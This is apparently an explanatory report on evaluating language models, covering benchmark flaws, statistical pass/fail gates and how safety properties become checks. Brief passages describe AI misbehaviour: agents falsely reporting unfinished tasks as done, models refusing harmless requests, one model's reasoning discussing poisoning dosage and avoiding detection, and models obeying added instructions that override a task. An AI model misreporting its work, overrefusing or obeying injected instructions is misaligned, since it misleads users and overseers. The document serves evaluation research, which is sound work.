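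Their score counts every case in which an alteration changed whether the model was right, including changes from wrong to right. When they replaced names in a name-recognition task with names from less familiar regions, the altered sentences were often easier for the models. The score counts that as instability, and it does suggest that the model relies on the wording. A team that only wanted to know whether an alteration does harm would have to count the changes from right to wrong separately.

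Golsefid altered 100 grade-school maths problems to increasing degrees and gave the resulting 4,473 tests to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and odd formatting well. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, which they tended to answer instead of pointing out the problem. All four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when an added line told them to do something else, such as ignore part of the problem.

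The result about conflicting instructions depends on a debatable assertion. A model passes only if it gives the original answer, which is the right standard only if the model should ignore the added line. But a model that obeys the line may just be doing what the user asked last. The failure rates are out of date because developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones, but it is still hard to decide which answer should count as right.

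### The ChatGPT drift study

A 2023 dispute shows how much a test result can depend on the choice of inputs and grading rule. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. Its first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI's best model was getting worse.

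Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that a test asking models whether 500 numbers were prime had used only primes. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They then gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so the original test had measured which answer each version favoured. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction, which explains why its score had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. When the models appeared to work through the problem, they mostly listed the possible divisors and then said that none of them fitted, without doing the divisions.

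Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. The table gives GPT-4's results on this test and on a programming test that had a similar problem.

| Check | What counts as a pass | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | The answer "yes" | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites (revised) | The correct answer, "yes" or "no" | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code exactly as returned (both versions) | The whole reply runs and solves the problem | 52% | 10% |
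| Code with surrounding text removed (revised) | The code runs and solves the problem | 52% | 70% |

The June score of 51.1% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The choice of composite numbers may explain the March score of 84.0%, which otherwise suggests real skill and seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, each greater than 30, so that the last digit wouldn't reveal whether a number was composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. GPT-4 may have used a more sophisticated method, but the score alone is not enough to show that it did.

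For the programming test, Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window but stop the reply from running as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor identified this as the cause of the drop in its score, but they weren't quite right that the study never evaluated whether the code was correct, because the judge also ran LeetCode's tests. With the extra text removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, nine more than the March version.

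Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The instructions were to return "the code only", so software that passed GPT-4's replies directly to another program would have broken in June, while someone reading the code in a chat window would have noticed an improvement. A suite can include both checks as separate test cases to show whether a drop comes from the code or from the text around it.

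The revised paper contains other drops of this kind. When asked to answer yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. In Chen and colleagues' example, the June version used the brackets but started the answer with a capital letter. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June.

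Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does given a particular prompt). They found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined, but they agreed that a change in behaviour can break products built on the model. A regression test measures behaviour, so it can fail even when the new model is more capable than the old one.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

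### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Somebody has to write the tests that code is run against, even though this looks like the most objective of the five types of assertion. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark built from real problem reports, has two sets of tests for each task. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is repaired. The other passes before the repair and should still pass after it. The model sees neither set, and its repair has to pass both.

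To get these tests right, OpenAI worked with software engineers in 2024 to review 1,699 tasks, with three experts on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 of those tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138.

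In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task was to change a code-diagramming program so that it took account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

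In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't requested. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults with a single change. The benchmark described only one of the faults, but its tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI calls such tests "wide", and they too reject correct work.

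The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a model had struggled with. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't audit may contain more. If no model could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models did solve such tasks, apparently because they had seen the published fixes in training.

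A test can also be too loose and accept wrong work. In the mathematics task, the problem report gave one example of a calculation with a missing answer. If the tests had tried only that example, a repair that added the missing answer for those numbers alone would have passed. OpenAI says good tests should resist such shortcuts, but it does not say how many of the benchmark's tests are too loose.

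The audit was also poorly suited to finding loose tests. A loose test makes a task easier to pass, so o3 would tend to solve it consistently, and the task would never enter the sample of 138. To find loose tests, reviewers would have to read repairs that passed, which teams have less reason to do because nothing appears to be wrong. An easier first step is to give the grader some answers known to be bad. If anyone had submitted "yes" 500 times to the prime-number test, the perfect score would have exposed the fault before the paper came out.

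## How a noisy score becomes a pass or a fail

Once a grader has marked every output, the suite has a score, such as 181 acceptable replies out of 200. A second run would probably give a slightly different score, even if the model had not changed. A gate turns this noisy score into a pass or a fail, so some results depend on luck.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of noise is sampling, since a model picks its words partly by chance. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed problems from one family twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second. The totals differed by only one, but the verdict changed on seven of the 18 problems. Opus 5 accepted all 18 sound versions both times, so some cases vary far more than others.

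The choice of test cases matters too. The online shop's 200 questions are a sample of what customers might ask, and a different 200 would give a different score even if the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise. Measured as variances (squared standard deviations), the two add up:

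total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Asking each question many times and averaging the results removes most of the prediction noise, but data noise shrinks only if the team adds questions. Wang compared pairs of models on a range of benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Those benchmarks all measured correctness, so this may not hold for a property such as politeness.

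Graders also disagree. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) had two OpenAI models grade 1,200 answers on whether the supplied documents supported them. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4o would score the supported one higher about 78% of the time and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o's figure ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on another collection. The cheaper model always returned correctly formatted scores with plausible explanations, so a team that only read its output would have had no reason to doubt its scores.

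A grader's consistent errors don't average out. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of good replies and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. A chatbot that is right 92% of the time would score 91.8% on average, and one that is right 89% of the time would score 89.4%. The grader's errors shrink the average gap from 3 points to 2.3, however many questions the test has.

Finally, the computing hardware adds some variation, even when developers switch off the model's random choice of words. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) attributes this to rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend slightly on the order of addition, and to servers grouping requests into batches that change with traffic. For an agent, one different word early on can change everything it does afterwards. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 attempts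 at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was still more than 1.5 points with the randomness setting at zero.

Jarmak also describes a comparison in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 across five tasks, entirely because of a 0.3 lead on one of them. After three more runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

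### A 90% gate with 200 cases

Suppose the shop releases a chatbot only if at least 180 of its 200 replies are acceptable. Let *p* be the chatbot's true rate, meaning the share of acceptable replies it would give over an endless supply of similar questions. If the replies are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ<sub>k=180…200</sub> C(200, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>200−k</sup>

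where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 200. The table gives the results for one chatbot that deserves to pass and one that doesn't, with the threshold kept at 90%.

| Cases in the suite | Chatbot with a true rate of 92% fails | Chatbot with a true rate of 89% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.2% | 37.7% |
| 500 | 4.5% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 16.9% |
| 2,000 | under 0.1% | 8.0% |

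With 200 cases, the gate stops the better chatbot about one time in eight and lets the worse one through more than one time in three. A larger suite reduces both errors, but slowly, because the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the true rate) falls only with the square root of the number of cases. It is about 2.1 points with 200 cases, and the shop would need 800 to halve it. Even with a huge suite, a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 90% passes slightly more than half the time.

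### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A regression test has an advantage over a fixed threshold because the old and new versions can answer the same questions. Suppose the old chatbot passes 180 of the 200 cases and the new one passes 172, a drop of four percentage points. The new version fails 14 cases that the old one passed and passes 6 that the old one failed.

The standard tool for this is McNemar's test, which, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains, counts only the cases on which the two versions disagree. Here there are 20. If the change made the chatbot neither better nor worse, each of the 20 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

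*p* = 2 × [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 6)] / 2<sup>20</sup> = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

(This *p* is a p-value, not the true rate.) By the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05, the drop could be chance, but that doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. If the change breaks 7% of cases and repairs 3%, a test with 200 cases will give a p-value below 0.05 only about a third of the time. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real difference the test's power.

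Comparing the two averages is weaker still. A comparison that treats 180 and 172 as scores from two unrelated sets of questions gives a p-value of about 0.22. It has to allow for the possibility that one version got an easier set, although both had the same one. In symbols, if *A* and *B* are the two versions' results on a question,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term, the covariance, is large when both versions tend to succeed on the same questions. Comparing averages leaves it out. In this example, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points without pairing and 2.2 points with pairing.

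Comparing averages also ignores how many cases changed in each direction. If nine cases had newly failed and only one had newly passed, the scores would still be 180 and 172, and comparing the averages would still give a p-value of 0.22, while the paired test would give 0.02.

Wang calculates the smallest difference that meets the 0.05 standard on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when both models solve about half of them. The difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points, depending on the models, with both pairing and many answers per question. Wang's rule of thumb for one answer per question is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For the shop, that would be 2.1 points, close to the 2.2 in the example.

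Real comparisons often give similarly uncertain results. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) compared two ways of having a second model work on a question after a first model has. On a set of difficult science questions, one method was right on 16 questions that the other got wrong, and wrong on 7 that the other got right. It led by 4.5 points, with a p-value of 0.095.

The 14 new failures are worth reading whatever the p-value is. If 12 of them involve gift vouchers, the shop has probably found a real fault. Rerunning the cases can help separate faults from chance, but the shop should rerun all 20 on both versions. Rerunning only the 14 failures would favour the new version, because its unlucky failures could turn into passes while its lucky passes went unchecked.

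### The inconclusive verdict

A test can return "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence for a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a rule based on a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

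In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. With 45 successes in 50 runs, the confidence interval starts at about 79%, below the threshold, so the result is inconclusive. With 90 in 100, the interval starts at about 83%, and the result is still inconclusive. With 180 in 200, the interval starts at 85.06%, so the agent passes.

That last result barely passes. With 179 successes, the interval would start at 84.5% and the verdict would be inconclusive. The verdict also depends on the formula. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact but more cautious, starts just below 85% for the same 180 successes, so the agent would not pass. A third verdict therefore moves the sharp cutoff rather than removing it, but crossing the new cutoff by luck is less harmful because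 the result on the other side is "inconclusive" and not "fail".

At the shop's 90% gate, the rule returns a pass for 189 or more acceptable replies, a fail for 171 or fewer, and "inconclusive" for anything in between. The chatbot with a true rate of 89% now passes only 0.5% of the time instead of 37.7%. But 92% of its runs are inconclusive, as are 88% of the better chatbot's. Two hundred replies are too few to tell the two chatbots apart, which was not apparent when the only possible results were pass and fail. The better chatbot would need about 1,700 replies to pass 80% of the time.

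Running agents this many times is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost between $25,000 and $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can save money. After each run, it compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, for example a true rate of 90% and a true rate of 80%. It stops as soon as one explains them sufficiently better than the other. With a 5% risk of a false fail and a 10% risk of a false pass, Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 runs under either hypothesis, compared with around 100 for a test of fixed size. Bhardwaj's example gives 34 runs for an agent that has dropped to 80%, but the formula in the paper doesn't support that figure.

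Wald's stopping points account for repeated checking. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't, so running extra cases until the interval clears the threshold gives a bad agent another chance to pass at each check.

Another use of the middle verdict is to call in a person. The system that Zeloni and colleagues built estimates the probability that a new version is more than three points worse than the old one. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%. In its stricter setting, it sends the release to a reviewer if the probability is between 40% and 80%. They compared it in simulations with a simple rule that releases any version scoring no more than three points below the old one. With 200 cases, the results were:

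| True change in quality | Simple rule releases | System releases | Sends to a reviewer | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The improvement is modest, and achieving it means reviewing about one in five harmless changes. It comes mainly from the system being stricter. When Zeloni and colleagues raised the starting point for review to 50%, the system released worse versions about as often as the simple rule did, and sometimes more often. The system also treats the two versions' results as unrelated samples even when both answered the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues defend this as deliberate caution, but it gives up the advantage of pairing, and they list a paired version as future work.

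### Many checks and many tries

A release usually has to pass many checks. If each of 100 independent checks wrongly fails a sound build 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails it is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, so most sound builds would be blocked. Fewer would be blocked if the checks tended to fail together, but the problem would remain.

Bhardwaj's suite fails if any scenario in it fails, so the paper adds the Holm-Bonferroni correction. This sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With 100 checks and an overall false-fail risk of 5%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/100, or 0.0005, before the suite reports any regression. The next has to be at most 0.05/99, and so on. The correction reduces statistical power, so a real regression that affects only one check has to be much larger for the suite to detect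 it. A team can avoid part of this loss by blocking releases on a few important checks and only tracking the rest.

Engineers more often deal with false fails by rerunning the check and accepting any pass. A check that wrongly fails a sound build 1% of the time will fail it three times in a row only about once in a million. But retries can also hide an intermittent fault. A chatbot that passes a check half the time has a 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%, chance of passing at least once in three tries. The log then records a pass, although about half of customers get the bad reply.

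The same thing happens when a team reruns a whole suite. The chatbot with a true rate of 89% passes the shop's gate 37.7% of the time on one run, and would pass at least one of three independent runs 76% of the time. If every run used the same 200 questions, that chance would be somewhat lower, because only the replies would change.

An erratic test in ordinary software is usually defective, but with a language model it may be accurately measuring an erratic model. Retrying makes sense when the infrastructure failed, for instance because a server timed out before the model could answer. *ExecCritic* (2026), which describes a release process for coding agents, requires the team to decide how to handle retries and such errors before running either version. Otherwise, engineers could blame a failure on the server after seeing which version it hurts. The process excludes cases with infrastructure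 failures from the quality comparison but still counts them towards the error rate, which has its own gate.

### One success or all successes

A retry rule changes the property that the test measures. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in *k* tries and pass<sup>k</sup> for the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs of a task, *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the usual estimates:

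pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass<sup>k</sup> = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For a model with nine successes in ten runs, pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include a success. Its pass<sup>3</sup> is 70%, because 84 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart two scores can be on a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One score credits a model for succeeding at least once, while the other credits it only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

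The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success was enough (the lenient score), but they averaged 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed (the strict score). Among 12 models from three companies, the lenient score was always at least 98.5%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so a gate based on the lenient score could hardly have distinguished these models.

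Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. They also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families, because a model that fails one variant is likely to fail the others in its family. Likewise, if the shop's 200 questions are really 50 questions in four wordings each, they may provide little more information than 50 cases.

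The right measure depends on how people will use the model. If a programmer can run the code and ask again when it fails, one success in several tries may be enough. The shop's customers see only one reply and can't tell whether it is wrong, so the chatbot needs to be right every time.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends the strict measure for releases, with three to five runs per case. For example, a model might have to pass every run on at least 95% of the ordinary cases. This is demanding, because a model with a 1% chance of failing each run would pass all five on only about 95% of cases. But a few runs are weak evidence about any single case. A chatbot that invents a refund policy one time in ten will pass all three runs 73% of the time, and all five 59% of the time. The section on rare failures covers how many clean runs would be enough.

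### Jumps that the measure creates

Strict scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, appeared abruptly once language models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently, it gets a ten-digit answer entirely right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. Raising *p* from 70% to 80% lifts the share of perfect answers only from 3% to 11%, while raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the share from 35% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, much of the suddenness disappeared.

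The strict measure is valid, since an invoice with one wrong digit out of ten is still wrong. But a team that tracks only perfect answers gets little warning before the jump.

A threshold adds a second bend to the curve. As a chatbot's true rate rises from 86% to 94% in steps of two points, its chance of passing the shop's gate rises from 6% to 23%, 56%, 88% and 99%. The verdicts might be "fail, fail, pass, pass, pass", which suggests a jump between the second version and the third, although each version improved by the same amount. Keeping the score and its margin of error next to the verdict avoids this misreading.

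### Setting the threshold by cost

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, so the best place for it depends on what each error costs. If a share *b* of the candidates is bad, the expected cost per candidate is

*b* × (cost of a false pass) × P(pass if bad) + (1 − *b*) × (cost of a false fail) × P(fail if sound)

Suppose that nine in ten of the shop's candidates have a true rate of 92% and one in ten has a true rate of 89%, which the shop considers unacceptable. With 200 cases, the cheapest thresholds are:

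| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false fail | Cheapest threshold | Sound chatbot fails | Bad chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 175 (87.5%) | 1.0% | 78.9% |
| 10 times as much | 182 (91%) | 25.1% | 21.8% |
| 100 times as much | 188 (94%) | 81.8% | 1.1% |

The threshold that costs the shop least differs from the quality standard. If a false pass and a false fail cost the same, the best threshold is below the quality of the chatbots the shop wants to stop, because bad candidates are rare and most low scores come from sound ones. If a false pass costs 100 times as much as a false fail, the best threshold is so strict that it blocks four out of five sound chatbots, and the shop should probably pay for a larger suite. With 1,000 cases and a threshold of 91%, about 11% of sound chatbots would fail and about 2% of bad ones would pass.

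The harm from each kind of error and the share of bad candidates are guesses, and developers who make them have an interest in the result, since a false fail hurts them sooner than a false pass does. Whoever makes the guesses should write them down before anyone sees a score, so that other people can at least challenge them. *ExecCritic* requires the release owner to set the minimum improvement, the cost budget and the list of cases before either version runs.

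## Turning a safety property into a yes-or-no check

The online shop could grade its chatbot against a written refund policy. Developers who want a model to be safe usually start from a vaguer goal, such as "does not help with serious harm", and have to turn it into a check themselves. The check captures only part of what the goal means, and anyone who relies on the result needs to know what it leaves out.

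### "Never" and "less than once in a thousand"

A safety property can be a claim about every input or a claim about a rate. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output on input *x*, and let bad(*y*) equal 1 if output *y* shows the forbidden behaviour and 0 otherwise. "Never does X" then means

bad(*f*(*x*)) = 0 for every possible *x*

and "does X less than once in a thousand" means

P(bad(*f*(*x*)) = 1) < 0.001 for *x* drawn at random from a stated population

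One counterexample refutes the claim that a model never fails in a particular way, and no sample of clean results can prove it. The claim that the model fails less than once in a thousand inputs can still be true after a few counterexamples. A large enough sample can support that claim, but only for the population that supplied the inputs. A rate measured on ordinary customers' questions is a poor guide to how often the model fails when people try to misuse it, because they choose their inputs to make it fail.

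The claim that a language model "never" does something is usually false if taken literally, because the model gives every possible next word some probability, however tiny. Almost any text could eventually appear unless other software blocks it. People who say "never" generally mean "very rarely", and stating the rate would be clearer.

For ordinary software, engineers can prove that some properties hold for every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They establish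 that a program started from any of 239 test entry points will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs instead reason from the program's structure, as Dijkstra recommended, on a scale that used to be impractical. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

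The guarantees apply only to those entry points and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). More importantly, "does not crash" has an exact definition, which a library can satisfy even if it returns a wrong answer. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "helps with serious harm", so a comparable proof isn't possible.

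Developers can still get absolute guarantees about a system that contains a model if they put the rule in the code around the model. If the shop's payment tool rejects any refund above $100, "no single refund exceeds $100" holds whatever the chatbot requests. The chatbot could still issue two $100 refunds, so the wording of the rule matters here too. Developers can still only estimate how often the chatbot's messages to customers break a rule.

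### From "does not help with serious harm" to a verdict

To test this property, a developer has to settle its scope, the observable sign of a failure, the grader and the tolerance.

Defining the scope of a check includes deciding what counts as serious harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. The policy treats neutral information on most of these subjects as safe. None of the five categories is about drugs or illegal weapons, which have their own categories in the Arabic benchmark from *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026). A developer who took the five categories as the whole of "serious harm" could pass a model that explains how to make a bomb, because no test in the suite would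 cover bomb-making.

Scope also includes which part of the output to grade. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning and the answers of 15 such models separately. When asked how to poison food, one model discussed dosage and ways to avoid detection in its reasoning, then refused. A test that grades only final answers would pass that output. The average difference between reasoning and answers was small, at most 0.03 points on a five-point scale, but the reasoning was worse in all 15 models. Whether this matters depends on who can read the reasoning, and leaving it out of scope is hard to defend if it reaches users or other software.

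The next step is to choose an observable sign. Testers can't watch the harm happen, so they need something visible in the text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told graders to look for willingness to comply, and instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This is a sensible test of whether the model tries to help, but the property as written is about whether it does help. Experts could instead check whether the instructions work, but that is slow and sometimes dangerous.

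The grader is usually a person, who is slow and has to read disturbing material, or a model, whose errors take some effort to find.

A yes-or-no check needs one threshold for how bad a reply must be to count as harmful and another for how many harmful replies the model may give. Schwinn and colleagues rated replies on five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 is partial help with significant caveats, so a reply that engages with the request but withholds the key details falls at level 2 and passes. *Schützen* (2026), a safety benchmark in German and Bulgarian, checks replies against a list of criteria, and in some areas of risk a reply can miss between one and four of them and still pass. This keeps harmless replies from failing over small flaws, but it can also pass a reply whose only miss is a serious one. The developer has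 to decide how many harmful replies to allow, and a claim that the model "never" gives one sets that number at zero.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

The simplest observable sign is whether the model refused, and many tests use it. It fails in three ways.

Many safe answers aren't refusals. *Schützen* distinguishes six kinds of safe answer, including refusal, a balanced discussion, general information with a warning, and an argument against the opinion in the question. General information was the most common in both languages. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave small open models further training on everyday instructions, put 1,840 harmful requests to them, and graded the replies separately for compliance and harmful content. The models generally complied more often than they produced harmful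 content. During training, the smallest model complied more often but produced harmful content less often, so whether training made it safer depends on which measure is used.

A model can also refuse harmless requests. Abed and colleagues had people sort the safe replies in their Arabic tests into helpful answers, justified refusals and refusals with no clear safety reason. Refusals of this last kind made up 18.5% of all refusals for Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, and 6.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They all counted towards the model's safety score. Test designers usually address this by including harmless requests that look dangerous. About a quarter of the *Schützen* questions do this, using words such as "bomb" in an innocent context.

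The third problem is that a model can pass because it is incapable. A model too weak to give useful instructions satisfies "does not help with serious harm" as worded, but only until someone makes it more capable. Its pass is no evidence that it would decline if it could help. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, notes that a score of "refused" or "answered" cannot distinguish safe models from over-cautious, incapable or confused ones.

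Graders may also score an incapable model as dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some of their models on multiple-choice science questions, and those models then answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for flagging harmful content, marked many of these replies as unsafe. One Qwen model's measured harm rate rose from 27% to 49% after this training, and when the researchers read outputs from such models, they found incoherent replies that the grader had misjudged. A compliance check could make the same error, because a single letter is not a refusal either.

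Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence next to any safety score. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty would also help. If a pass requires a safe reply to the first and a useful reply to the second, a model that refuses everything will fail, and so will one that can't answer.

### From "does not falsely claim to have finished a task" to a verdict

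An agent that edits code or books travel usually ends with a report to the user. The agent fails the check only if it claims to have finished and the task is unfinished. An agent that says "I couldn't do this" passes because it has been honest.

The denominator changes the result more than one might expect. Suppose that two agents each attempt 100 tasks.

| | Tasks finished | Unfinished tasks reported as done | False claims per task | False claims per unfinished task |
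|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 5 of 5 | 5% | 100% |
| Agent B | 60 | 10 of 40 | 10% | 25% |

Users see fewer false claims from agent A. But agent A has never admitted a failure, and on harder tasks it would probably mislead people far more often than agent B. If a test allowed false claims on at most 7% of tasks, A would pass and B would fail. The rate of false claims per unfinished task is the better measure of honesty, and estimating it requires a suite with enough tasks that the agent cannot finish.

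| Step | A workable decision | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Coding tasks, final report only | False progress reports along the way |
| Observable sign | The report says the work is done, but a check of the final state fails | The difference between a lie and an honest mistake |
| Grader | A program checks the state and a model reads the report | Tasks whose completion no program can check |
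| Tolerance | A report that names the missing part passes, and at most 1% of unfinished tasks may have a false report | Reports that mention the missing part where few users would notice it |

The state check must also be correct. If it requires a function name that the task never mentioned, as some SWE-bench Verified tests did, an agent that did the work and said so will appear to have lied.

When a model does all the grading, the hardest cases are partial successes, where the agent did most of the work and reported the task as complete. Reynolds wrote 18 short test items and labelled 54 language-model outputs, 11 of them as partial successes. Three model graders then judged the same outputs under two conditions each. None of the six combinations recognised more than two of the 11, and the one with the best overall agreement never used the partial-success label. This was a small pilot with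 one person's labels, and most of the items were not agent tasks. Still, a grader that marks partial successes as full successes would miss the cases this property is about.

### How a model grader works, and how to check it

A model grader, which researchers often call an LLM judge, is a language model with written instructions. In a typical example, Alloula and colleagues tell the grader to decide whether a request is safe or unsafe, define "unsafe" by listing the five categories and their levels of severity, and insert the conversation to be graded. They then tell it to answer "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" with no explanation. The researchers turned off the random choice of words as far as possible, but the answers still varied a little, so they ran every grader five times.

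To check a grader, developers have people label a sample of the same material, then count both kinds of error the grader makes. Recall is the share of truly unsafe replies that the grader catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies that it flags. People usually quote accuracy, the share of all replies the grader gets right, but accuracy can be badly misleading when most replies are safe.

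In *Schützen*, Llama Guard 4 agreed with people on 88.2% of Bulgarian replies, compared with 85.5% for GPT-4.1. But its average recall across the safe and unsafe classes was 50.1%, and a grader that called everything safe would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 58.4%, which is still poor. A developer who chose the grader with the higher accuracy would have picked Llama Guard 4, which caught almost none of the unsafe replies.

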